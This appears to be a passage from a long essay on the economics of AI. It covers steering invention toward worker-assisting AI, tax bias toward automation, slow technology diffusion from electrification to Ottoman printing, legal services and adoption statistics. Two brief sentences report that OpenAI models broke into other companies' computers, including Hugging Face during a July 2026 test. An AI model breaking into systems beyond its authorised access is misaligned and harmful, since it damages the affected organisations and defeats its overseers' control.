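|---|---|---|
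| Start: capital earns 50% of output, owners take 10% of pay | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| Technology that uses more capital (capital earns 60%) | 1.15 | 0.32 |
| Technology that uses more labour (capital earns 40%) | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Starting technology, and owners pay workers 0.11 in cash | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Starting technology, but owners take 50% of pay | 1.19 | 0.20 |

In the second and third rows, the choice of technology moves the economy along the frontier. The last row is an inward shift, because workers respond to the lower pay by working less and total output falls. Owners are still better off than at the start, so they would oppose a reform that restored the starting position unless workers could compensate them and be trusted to keep paying. Acemoglu uses this to explain why countries keep inefficient institutions and sometimes block useful machines.

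In the two rows that matter most for policy, workers get 0.54, but owners keep 0.95 if the government transfers cash and only 0.92 if it changes the technology. So in this model steering invention is the second-best way to help workers, and the case for it depends on the cash transfer being unavailable. Cash transfers are often unavailable because owners can hide income or move it abroad. The model also leaves out any effect of the transfer on how much people work or invest.

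Institutions influence the choice of technology through its cost. Inventors in the model weigh the extra output from a technology against the cost of developing it. A subsidy for capital-intensive technology reduces that cost. A research community that already prefers such technology also reduces it, so Acemoglu gives norms and ideology as much attention as law. He thinks the belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, partly reflects a view about whom machines should replace. The frontier moves inward and most workers lose if firms use AI for jobs that people still do better, but it moves outward and the gains are more equal if AI makes workers more productive. Acemoglu presents both possibilities in the lecture without estimating how likely either is.

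### Fuel prices, patents and solar panels

The best evidence that prices redirect invention comes from energy. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) studied American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that included two oil crises. It compared energy prices with the share of patents that went to energy technologies, such as solar power and waste heat recovery, and controlled for the useful knowledge already available to inventors. A 10% rise in energy prices led to about 3.5% more energy patenting in the long run. More than half the effect appeared within five years.

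However, oil crises are not laws, and everyone in the country faced the same prices. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Martin and Van Reenen, 2016) offers a better comparison, covering about 3,400 firms and individual inventors in the car industry across 80 countries. Fuel prices differ widely between countries, largely because of tax, and each firm depends on different national markets. The researchers estimated the fuel price relevant to each firm from the countries where it had previously sought patents. When that price rose by 10%, the firm filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6% fewer on combustion engines.

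The same study found strong path dependence. Firms that had mostly worked on combustion engines tended to continue, partly because that was the technology their engineers knew. In the study's simulation, fuel prices had to rise about 40% above their 2005 level for the stock of clean knowledge to overtake the dirty stock within roughly fifteen years. Few governments could impose a tax that large and stay in office. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since many describe things that nobody ever makes.

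A government can encourage a technology by paying for it instead of taxing the alternative, as Germany did with solar panels. From 2000, German law guaranteed the owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour fed into the grid, many times the market price of electricity, for twenty years. Manufacturers responded to the demand by building larger factories, at first in Germany and Japan and later mostly in China. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, to roughly 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

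Solar panel prices had been falling long before the German law, so it is hard to say how much of the decline subsidies caused. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the world's total production has doubled, and ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89%. But while more production lowers prices, lower prices also increase sales and therefore production. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) traces the decline to engineering changes, such as thinner silicon and larger plants, and then examines what caused each change. It attributes about 60% of the decline between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market. This estimate rests on some debatable assumptions, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have built those factories without guaranteed buyers. German households paid for much of this support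 through a surcharge on their electricity bills, which peaked at 6.88 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017.

Both sides of the AI debate use energy as an example. Drago responds to Barnett and colleagues' argument about substitutes for nuclear power by pointing out that renewable energy became a competitive substitute for fossil fuels only after sustained support from governments and investors. The history of solar power supports him, since a cheap alternative existed partly because of policy. But he overstates the change when he puts renewables at close to half of electricity production. They produced 32% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025*. Their share of generating capacity was close to half, but their share of production was lower, partly because solar panels produce nothing at night.

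### The case for AI that assists

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want to steer the development of AI toward technology that benefits workers, much as subsidies steered invention toward solar power. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by extending what workers can do. Many useful tools fail this test. An electric cable stripper makes electricians faster, but the extra work they complete may lower what they can charge. A robot that installs the cable makes their skill worthless. A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin, lets a medical technician do something that once required a blood sample, a laboratory and a doctor, so it helps technicians but exposes other workers to competition. Only technologies that create new kinds of skilled work, as fibre-optic networks did for electricians,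 are unambiguously pro-worker.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. They think AI is well suited to creating more new kinds of work, because it can help with decisions that require judgement, whereas older software could only follow fixed rules. An AI assistant can also be useful even if it makes mistakes, as long as its user catches them, but a system that acts alone has to be right almost every time.

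The examples are suggestive rather than conclusive. Engineers at the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time with an AI assistant, but nobody has data on how it affected wages. The clearest result comes from a Chinese delivery platform that gave riders with hearing impairments a chatbot to make phone calls for them. Customers had rated these riders lower than others, but their ratings caught up. This is an impressive gain from a simple tool, though the tool removed a specific obstacle that one group faced.

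Even if such tools are good for firms as well as workers, a firm may prefer to automate the jobs in which workers have enough bargaining power to earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns 100 in a job but could earn only 60 in another, and a machine does the same work for 80. The firm saves 20 by installing the machine, but society spends 80 on work that a person whose time is worth 60 elsewhere could have done. Acemoglu and colleagues add that AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and that many of their researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal.

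The economist Joshua Gans isn't convinced that the idea of pro-worker AI is clear enough to act on. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he shares the wish for technology that raises welfare and reduces inequality, but says that after reading the paper he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. He has some grounds for complaint, because the paper recommends relaxing licensing rules so that nurses with AI tools can do more of what doctors do, yet it classifies such tools as having ambiguous effects on workers. Officials deciding which AI projects deserve grants would often face the same problem.

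Its nine policies include research grants, prizes, stricter antitrust enforcement, a greater say for workers, and legal rights for people whose work companies use to train AI. Public purchasing is probably the most powerful. Government insurance pays for 43% of American health care, and public money covers 92% of school spending, so officials in both sectors could create demand for tools that support nurses and teachers. Federal funding for AI research was close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, which seems too small to redirect the industry as a whole.

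### Taxes on people and on software

The tax system already steers firms towards software. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, including income and payroll taxes. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, mainly because firms could deduct the full cost of such investments at once instead of spreading it over several years. That provision began to expire in 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in July 2025.

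Suppose a task costs 100 before tax if a person does it and 115 if software does, and taxes add 30% to the cost of the person and 5% to the cost of the software. The firm then pays 130 for the person and about 121 for the software, so it automates, even though the software uses more resources. In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, moving to the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4%.

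The difference in tax rates is large enough that the direction of the bias is hard to dispute, but raising the tax on software would be an imprecise remedy. The low rate also makes AI that helps workers cheaper, including the electrician's assistant, so raising it would discourage that kind of AI along with the kind that replaces workers. Cutting taxes on labour would help people whichever kind firms used. A tax on automation alone would avoid the problem in principle, but tax inspectors would have to decide whether a program had replaced somebody, which the firm itself may not know.

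Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, find that steering does more good where social safety nets are inefficient, which fits the two rows with 0.54 in the table above. They also find that as technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering rise until a critical point and then decline, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. If work provides little of anyone's income, making it slightly more valuable helps little, and steering should increasingly aim at improving people's lives in other ways.

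The 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* suggests that an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour, if the goods concerned take a lot of labour to produce, and if the workers affected are relatively poor. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. The 2025 paper recommends steering technology in the short term while building new systems of support for the long term. This is sensible because nobody is sure when the critical point will come.

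### Whether full substitutes win

Barnett and colleagues think that steering AI towards assistance can't last, and they use cleaning a room to explain why. One could give a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, or build a humanoid robot that cleans the room alone. Even the best equipment needs someone in the room to use it, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues believe the same reasoning applies to almost every job. They accept that AI will assist people in the short run, but only because its abilities are still limited.

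Acemoglu and colleagues describe an existing example of the first approach, an AI assistant for cleaners developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest. The assistant shows a cleaner which product will remove a grease stain, plays a video of the technique and checks the finished work with a camera. It may well make cleaners more capable, but it does not address the limit that Barnett and colleagues point to.

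Still, the room-cleaning example shows that robots can multiply faster than cleaners, not that they are cheaper. If a robot cleans a room for $12 and a cleaner with an assistant does it for $8, hotels will employ cleaners however many robots a factory could produce. The argument holds only if the cost of robots keeps falling until it is below any wage a cleaner could live on. That seems plausible in the long run for a lot of work, though less so where customers want a person, as many do for childcare. But the long run could mean ten years or sixty, and in sixty years most of today's cleaners will have retired.

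Acemoglu and colleagues say that AGI is probably distant and that it would be foolish to treat its arrival as certain. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it is enough for their purposes, because tools for nurses and electricians could pay for themselves within a few years.

Drago's argument doesn't depend on AGI being distant. He expects AI that assists people to have a learning curve, as solar panels did. Individuals far outnumber companies and adopt new products faster, so developers who sell to them should get more feedback and improve their products sooner. He also expects people who fear for their jobs to pay for tools that keep them employable. He wants AI systems that are loyal to one person and trained on that person's knowledge, cheap models that small groups can run themselves, and very capable AI for narrow fields such as biology. His company, Workshop Labs, is working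 on the first of these, so he has a commercial interest in this approach.

He also argues that timing matters, because ordinary people can only support such a market while they still have wages to spend. This is another case of path dependence, and a stronger reason to act early than any forecast of which approach will eventually win. But relying on workers' spending is also a weakness in his argument, because a company deciding whether to replace a department may be able to spend millions, while each employee can afford perhaps a subscription. He acknowledges that assistance may not stay competitive at every task forever and that both futures are speculative. When he wrote in late 2025, he could also point out that AI agents were clumsy, which gave assistants an advantage. That advantage is unlikely to last, since OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies' computers by the following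 July.

### Where energy is a poor guide to AI

A subsidy for AI that assists workers could also speed up automation, because AI that assists and AI that replaces usually run on the same general-purpose model. Making the model better at diagnosing electrical faults helps electricians, but it also helps anyone trying to do without them. Companies can even train the replacement on records of how their experts work, a practice that Acemoglu and colleagues want intellectual property law to discourage. Subsidizing solar power doesn't help coal in this way, because solar panels and coal plants are separate technologies.

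A country can measure the carbon it wants to tax, since burning a given amount of coal releases a predictable amount of carbon dioxide, but no such measure exists for the effect of software on skills. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that there is little technological difference between the cleaners' assistant and the app through which Amazon manages and dismisses delivery drivers. They attribute the contrast to the companies' intentions, since one wants to support workers and the other seems to want to control them. But an employer could buy the assistant and use it for surveillance. For tools of this kind, rules about monitoring and dismissal may protect workers better than any attempt to influence what engineers invent.

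Electricity from a solar panel runs a fridge as well as electricity from coal, so a household loses nothing by switching once the price is right. An employer choosing between an AI assistant and an AI system that replaces the worker faces a different choice, because only the replacement removes the wage. If the wage is the larger cost, making the assistant cheaper may not be enough to persuade the employer to choose it. Suppose the wage is $40,000 a year, the assistant costs $2,000 and the replacement costs $15,000. Even if the assistant were free, the employer would still pay $40,000, so the replacement would be the cheaper option unless the assistant made the worker far more productive.

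Energy policy also had decades to work. Solar power became cheap in most of the world twenty years after the German law of 2000, and the inventors Popp studied took years to respond fully to higher prices. If AI can do most office work within ten years, a programme that slow would take effect too late to influence which systems companies build first.

The solar analogy fits particular uses of AI better than it fits the underlying models, especially when the government is the main customer. For example, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, could pay more for care that nurses provide using AI, as Acemoglu and colleagues propose. Developers would then have a guaranteed market for tools that nurses can use, much as German solar firms had for panels, and officials would not have to decide whether the underlying model was pro-worker. The higher payments would not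 affect a warehouse company that buys robots with its own money.

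## How rules, organisations and customs set the speed of adoption

A technology can be legal, affordable and useful and still take decades to change how people work. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries started using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The delay was over a century for steam and motor ships and less than twenty years for personal computers and mobile phones.

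If AI spreads slowly too, schools, courts and unions will have time to adjust, but patients and customers will wait longer for the benefits. Newer technologies have spread faster, so AI may not take 45 years. The cause of the delay matters more than its length, because only some causes disappear as a technology improves.

### From invention to reorganised work

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the steps by which a technology comes into use in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes to firms, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as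 Normal Technology*, illustrate the steps with programming.

| Step | Example | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model that can write code | Computing power, money, lack of new ideas |
| Product | A code editor built around the model | Unreliable output, knowledge that nobody has written down, privacy rules |
| Early use | A person makes a simple app with the editor | Habits, time to learn, safety testing, professional rules |
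| Reorganised work | Software tailored to each user | Job descriptions, contracts, liability, laws and norms |

A better model can remove some of these obstacles, such as unreliable output. It does much less about a contract or a licensing rule.

Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. When hospitals used the tool, it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Failures like this are a good reason for regulators to insist on testing, even though testing takes time.

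Law can also speed up adoption. The American ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, so firms could rely on contracts without paper signatures. Small drones spread quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for them in 2016. In both cases people already had the technology but lacked confidence about their legal position.

### Why factories took forty years to electrify

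Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took roughly two more decades to provide half of factory drive and reach half of homes.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept most of the shafts and belts. Under "group drive", a motor turned one section of shafting, which still drove several machines. The larger gains came from "unit drive", with a separate motor on each machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983),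 in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the resulting increase in output per worker and per unit of capital more important than the energy savings.

Owners had good reason to wait. Suppose an old steam plant costs 100 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost 70 a year to run and 400 to build. Replacing the old plant early saves 30 a year on an outlay of 400, a return of 7.5%, which is too low for an owner who borrows at 8%. Once the old plant wears out, the owner has to build a new one anyway. If another steam plant would cost 350, the electric one costs only 50 more and recovers the difference in under two years. The pace of adoption then depends largely on how long old plants last.

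Law and finance also affected how quickly factories adopted electricity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain that regulation of utilities largely moved from town governments to the states, which helped utilities raise capital and build regional networks. The real price of their electricity fell substantially after 1914–17. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) also points to transmission and finance as causes of delay. It reports that in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't.

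War and then new statutes ended mass immigration from Europe. Real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to reorganise. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1%.

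David and Wright attribute the surge to cheap power and expensive labour arriving together. If they are right, law had a large effect on electrification, but partly by accident, because the immigration restrictions that helped cause the productivity boom were not passed to get motors into factories.

### Differences between countries

Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in technology adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries. Their estimate doesn't separate the effect of law from other possible causes of late adoption in poor countries, such as a lack of money, schools or peace.

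Their earlier paper, *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (2009), gets closer to an answer. If established businesses block new technology, political institutions that make blocking easier should slow adoption most when the technology threatens to replace an existing one. They should matter much less when it has no close predecessor, because no business has a stake in blocking it. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern for 20 technologies in 23 countries. This is fairly good evidence that organised resistance slows adoption, because bad government in general would have slowed both kinds of technology. AI that drafts contracts or reads X-rays has a very close predecessor in the professionals who do that work now.

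The date a country first uses a technology can also mislead, because it doesn't show how widely the technology is used later. Two countries may both get their first computers in 1970, but forty years later one may have a computer on every desk and the other only a few in ministries. Comin and Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries have been catching up in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how intensively they use them. Figures on who has tried AI likewise don't show how much those people use it.

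### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1455, and by 1500 presses had operated in more than 200 European towns. Jewish refugees from Spain brought printing to Istanbul around 1493, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. But nobody there printed books in Ottoman Turkish until 1729, two years after Sultan Ahmed III gave Ibrahim Müteferrika permission to do so. The permission excluded religious works.

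Kathryn Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) found that the traditional explanation for the slow adoption of printing in the Ottoman Empire, a ban by the sultans, rests on later European accounts rather than on any surviving decree. According to the traditional story, Bayezid II outlawed printing on pain of death in 1485, and Selim I renewed the order in 1515. Other historians emphasise custom and cost. Readers valued handwritten books, which scribes supplied, and printers needed several hundred pieces of type because Arabic letters join up and change shape.

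Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin offer a political explanation in *The political economy of mass printing* (2012). Sultans relied on religious scholars to make their rule legitimate, and printing threatened the scholars' control over learning. Guns posed no such threat, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. This explains why the same government was eager for guns but indifferent or hostile to printing, both foreign technologies. The explanation doesn't depend on printing having been formally banned.

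Müteferrika's press had produced only 17 titles by 1742, and printing in Turkish stayed small until the nineteenth century. If a ban had been the only obstacle, we would expect many printers to have started work once it was lifted. But the permission covered only one enterprise and excluded the religious books that many people wanted most, so legal limits may also have slowed printing. The delay of more than 270 years probably resulted from custom, politics and weak demand reinforcing one another, rather than from any single decree.

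The Ottoman Empire's delay in adopting the printing press probably hurt its economy. Jeremiah Dittmar found in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that European cities with presses before 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without them. Nobody knows whether Ottoman cities, which had fewer readers and used a different script, would have gained as much.

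### The Amish and their neighbours

The Amish, a Christian community of roughly 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, decide about technology one device at a time. Each church district of a few dozen families has its own largely unwritten rules, which members reaffirm before communion twice a year. Their main concern is whether a device would weaken the community. Donald Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture* describes the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, who may ride in cars but not own them. They refuse electricity from the public grid but run workshop tools on compressed air. They may keep a telephone in a shared booth at the end of a lane, where long conversations are less convenient.

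Amish rules also change under economic pressure. When dairies began to demand refrigerated milk tanks in the 1960s, church leaders accepted tanks cooled by diesel engines but refused to let the dairies collect on Sundays, so the farmers kept both their customers and their day of rest. The Amish treat a technology's ownership, location and timing as separate questions, which allows finer choices than the usual one between accepting and rejecting it.

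The Amish have grown from a few thousand in 1900 despite refusing many technologies, because they have large families and most children stay. But they live in a country that protects them from many of the consequences of refusing. American soldiers defend them, and hospitals treat them with equipment they could not have built themselves. Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security in 1965, and in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) the Supreme Court let their children leave school after eighth grade. In Europe, where the Amish began, the last congregation merged with another church in 1937.

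Whole states have refused a technology for long only when something protected them or when rivals could not quickly turn the technology into power. The sea protected Japan for two centuries. The Ottomans had hostile neighbours and no protector, but they survived without Turkish printing for nearly three centuries, partly because they adopted guns, which their survival depended on. So a rich country could probably keep AI out of its courtrooms for a very long time. Refusing to use AI to defend its computer networks would be much riskier, unless an ally defended them.

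### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades to arrive. Their guide to the argument, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, centres on the claim that a more capable model affects society only after it has been turned into a product and people use it. They hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Individuals, firms and governments can therefore intervene at many points and need to worry less about how fast the models improve.

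They reject technological determinism because a technology's social effects depend on what people do with it. Few observers foresaw how many people would turn to chatbots for companionship, and AI had not swung elections in the way many had predicted. For the same reason, they call the thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. They want to keep the safety rules that are partly responsible for slow adoption in hospitals.

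For the most serious risks, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over "nonproliferation", which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Its examples of nonproliferation are licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The essay argues that such limits would have to become steadily harsher as training gets cheaper, and that one leak or flaw could do enormous damage if everyone relies on a few guarded models.

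*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's later reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, describes what resilience would involve. Governments would fund security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years. Attackers can download these programs as easily as anyone, but the programs became standard tools for defence.

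Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in this reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt new technology. This is a bigger problem for resilience than they allow. If hospitals take years to adopt a useful tool, they may take years to adopt a new defence, whereas a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to fix its systems, and limits on release keep a dangerous capability from criminals for six. The limits cut the period of exposure from 18 months to 12, which is well worth doing, but the hospital still needs the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so the practical disagreement is partly about how much a few months' delay would help. They doubt that governments can gain much more time than that, and they blame underinvestment in resilience on the number of agencies and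 legislators who would have to cooperate.

The claim that risks arise only at deployment now needs qualifying, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before any customer had them. One could count letting a model act on computers connected to the outside world as deployment, but then much of what happens inside a laboratory is also deployment, and the reassuring gap between the two is much smaller.

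### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper justice

Law is a good test case because legal work is mostly text, which language models handle well. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that American clients might not benefit because of professional rules, the contest between opposing lawyers, and the limited time of judges and clients.

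American states forbid people without a licence to apply the law to someone's particular circumstances. New York has a tick-box form for people sued over debts, but one of the defences listed is "laches", which means that the other side waited too long. A non-profit called Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and asked a federal court to protect them. The judge granted an order, but an appeals court threw it out because he had applied the wrong constitutional test. It is unclear whether a chatbot that gave the same help would break the law. LegalZoom, which automates routine documents, has faced lawsuits over unauthorised practice in at least four states since 2011.

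More than 70% of people sued over debts lose because they never respond. Even mediocre advice could help them a lot, so the rules on legal advice may block AI where it would do the most good. But those rules also protect people from bad advice, which language models do give.

Most states also stop anyone but lawyers from owning a law firm, which keeps out investors who might build large, efficient ones. In a 2017 survey that Curl and colleagues cite, lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and got paid for 1.6. They spent the rest of the day finding clients, doing administration and chasing bills. AI could do much of this work without practising law, and this may be the easiest saving to get.

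Even where the rules allow AI, opposing lawyers may use it to do more work rather than charge less. Suppose each side in a dispute spends $10,000 on one legal brief, and AI cuts the cost of a brief to $2,000. If one side files five briefs, the other will feel it has to answer with five of its own. Both clients still pay $10,000, neither has a better chance of winning, and the judge has ten briefs to read instead of two. Lawyers who charge by the hour have little reason to stop this.

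Something similar may have happened when documents went digital. Computers made documents much easier to search during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records, but they also multiplied the records. Large companies reported that their average annual costs for major lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. Curl and colleagues admit that nobody can say how much of that increase digitisation caused. Merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016, although some of the added length may protect clients against real risks.

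If AI does make lawsuits cheap to file, the number of judges will limit how quickly courts can resolve them. The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts two to five times as much litigation. Courts could hire more judges, make it harder to sue, or let cases wait. They could also give some of the work to AI, which Curl and colleagues accept within limits, though they want people to keep deciding cases. The argument is weakest for work without an opponent, such as writing a will, where the client just pays less for the document.

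Utah and Arizona began experiments letting firms owned by people who aren't lawyers offer legal services. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of authorised firms rose from 19 to 136 in Arizona. In Utah it fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the requirements, even though the regulator had received only twenty complaints. Both states had access to the same AI throughout. The figures show how quickly a court can open or close a market, but not whether clients paid less.

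### What the adoption figures measure

By 2026 one could find a statistic to support almost any view of how fast AI is spreading.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI, Census Bureau | 18% | 22%, eight months later |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents, McKinsey | 27% in 2025 | 40% in 2026 |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, McKinsey | 37% in 2025 | 37% in 2026 |
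| Weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI | 800 million in October 2025 | Over 900 million in February 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that its Claude models wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |

The Census figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), McKinsey's from *The state of AI in 2026*, and Anthropic's from *When AI builds itself* (2026). Merged code is code a company has accepted into its software.

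The adoption figures measure different things. Most American firms are small, so a count of firms mostly reflects small businesses such as plumbers and cafés, whereas McKinsey's figures on agents cover only very large companies. A count of ChatGPT users includes both people who use it all day and people who ask it for one recipe a week. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI as Normal Technology adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day.

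The wording of survey questions matters just as much. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both figures can't be right for the same behaviour among the same doctors, so the samples or the questions must have differed a lot.

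McKinsey's figures fit the history of electrification quite well. More large firms are scaling up agents, but the share seeing any effect on profit has stayed at 37%, much as factories once bought electric motors but kept their old drive shafts. It is still early in 2026, and some firms may be spending now for gains that will come later. If the share is still 37% after several more years of heavy spending, something other than delay must explain it.

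Anthropic's figure stands out because programmers face few of the obstacles in the first table. They need no licence, they can test code in minutes, and the people who build the tool also use it. But writing code is only part of a programmer's work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made this estimate with its own models, so some caution is warranted.

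### Whether AI can skip the slow steps

Critics from the AI Futures Project think Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters set the speed of adoption. A hospital used to buy a prediction tool only after months of meetings, but a doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking anyone. Because people can instruct a language model in ordinary language, they can add it to their existing work much as they would a new assistant, without rebuilding anything around it.

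The electric motor is an awkward precedent for this argument, because group drive also let owners adopt electricity without reorganising, and it brought only modest gains. A lawyer who drafts faster with AI but still waits for the same judge likewise gains only modestly. But the critics can fairly reply that sufficiently capable AI, unlike a motor, could plan the reorganisation and do much of the work itself. It could also staff new firms that have no old habits to change, just as new factories could use unit drive from the start. Professional rules would then matter even more, because an ownership rule can keep a new kind of law firm out of the market however well its AI works.

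The critics' other argument is harder to answer. They forecast that AI will matter most through its use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can put a new one to work immediately. If those models speed up AI research, capabilities could rise very quickly while hospitals are still testing products from years earlier.

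Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. A cleverer model doesn't remove the need for a clinical trial, for example. They wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, but they also said their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody builds it. Anthropic's figures for 2026 make "nowhere near" harder to defend, though they don't establish that anyone has built such AI, since people still supervise the work.

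Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI much more than its dangers. A new drug, for example, helps nobody until regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it. A cyberattack needs no such approval, and professional licences, hospital trials and office workers' habits do not slow down a company that uses its best model to build the next one. To slow that work, a government would need rules that cover how AI companies use their models internally.

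## Who receives the gains

When AI lets a firm produce more with the same work, the firm can pass the gain to workers as higher pay, to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, and the government takes part of it in tax. Competition and bargaining largely determine the split, and law affects both.

Suppose a furniture workshop buys a machine that adds $100,000 a year to its output, at current prices and after the cost of the machine. Under one set of rules, a cartel keeps prices up, the staff have no union and the government taxes profit at 20%. Under another, competition law has broken the cartel, so the workshop has to cut its prices, saving customers $30,000. A union wins the staff another $30,000 in pay, and the government taxes the remaining profit at 25%.

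| Who gains | First set of rules | Second set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | $0 | $30,000 |
| Workers, before income tax | $0 | $30,000 |
| Government, from profit tax | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Owners | $80,000 | $30,000 |

The machine is the same in both columns, but the government collects less profit tax under the second set of rules, even though the rate is higher, because less of the gain ends up as profit. So a country that spreads the gains from AI through wages and prices will have less profit to tax.

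A union's success in bargaining depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree. An owner who can replace strikers within a week will concede little. Workers can hold out longer if they have savings, unemployment benefit or other job offers. Laws on strikes, dismissal and benefits therefore affect pay even when they contain no rules about it.

The example assumes that the workshop keeps its staff, which it may not do. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that demand for labour depends on how much one more worker would add to output, and that this can fall while average output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day by hand, or 10 yards each. Four power looms with four attendants then make 120 yards a day, or 30 yards per attendant. Average output has tripled, but a fifth attendant would have no loom to tend and would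 add nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise pay to attract one.

### Wages in industrial Britain

Britain industrialised first, and its workers waited decades for their share of the gains. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages about 2.5-fold. Workers eventually got most of the gain, but many who lived through the first period had died by then.

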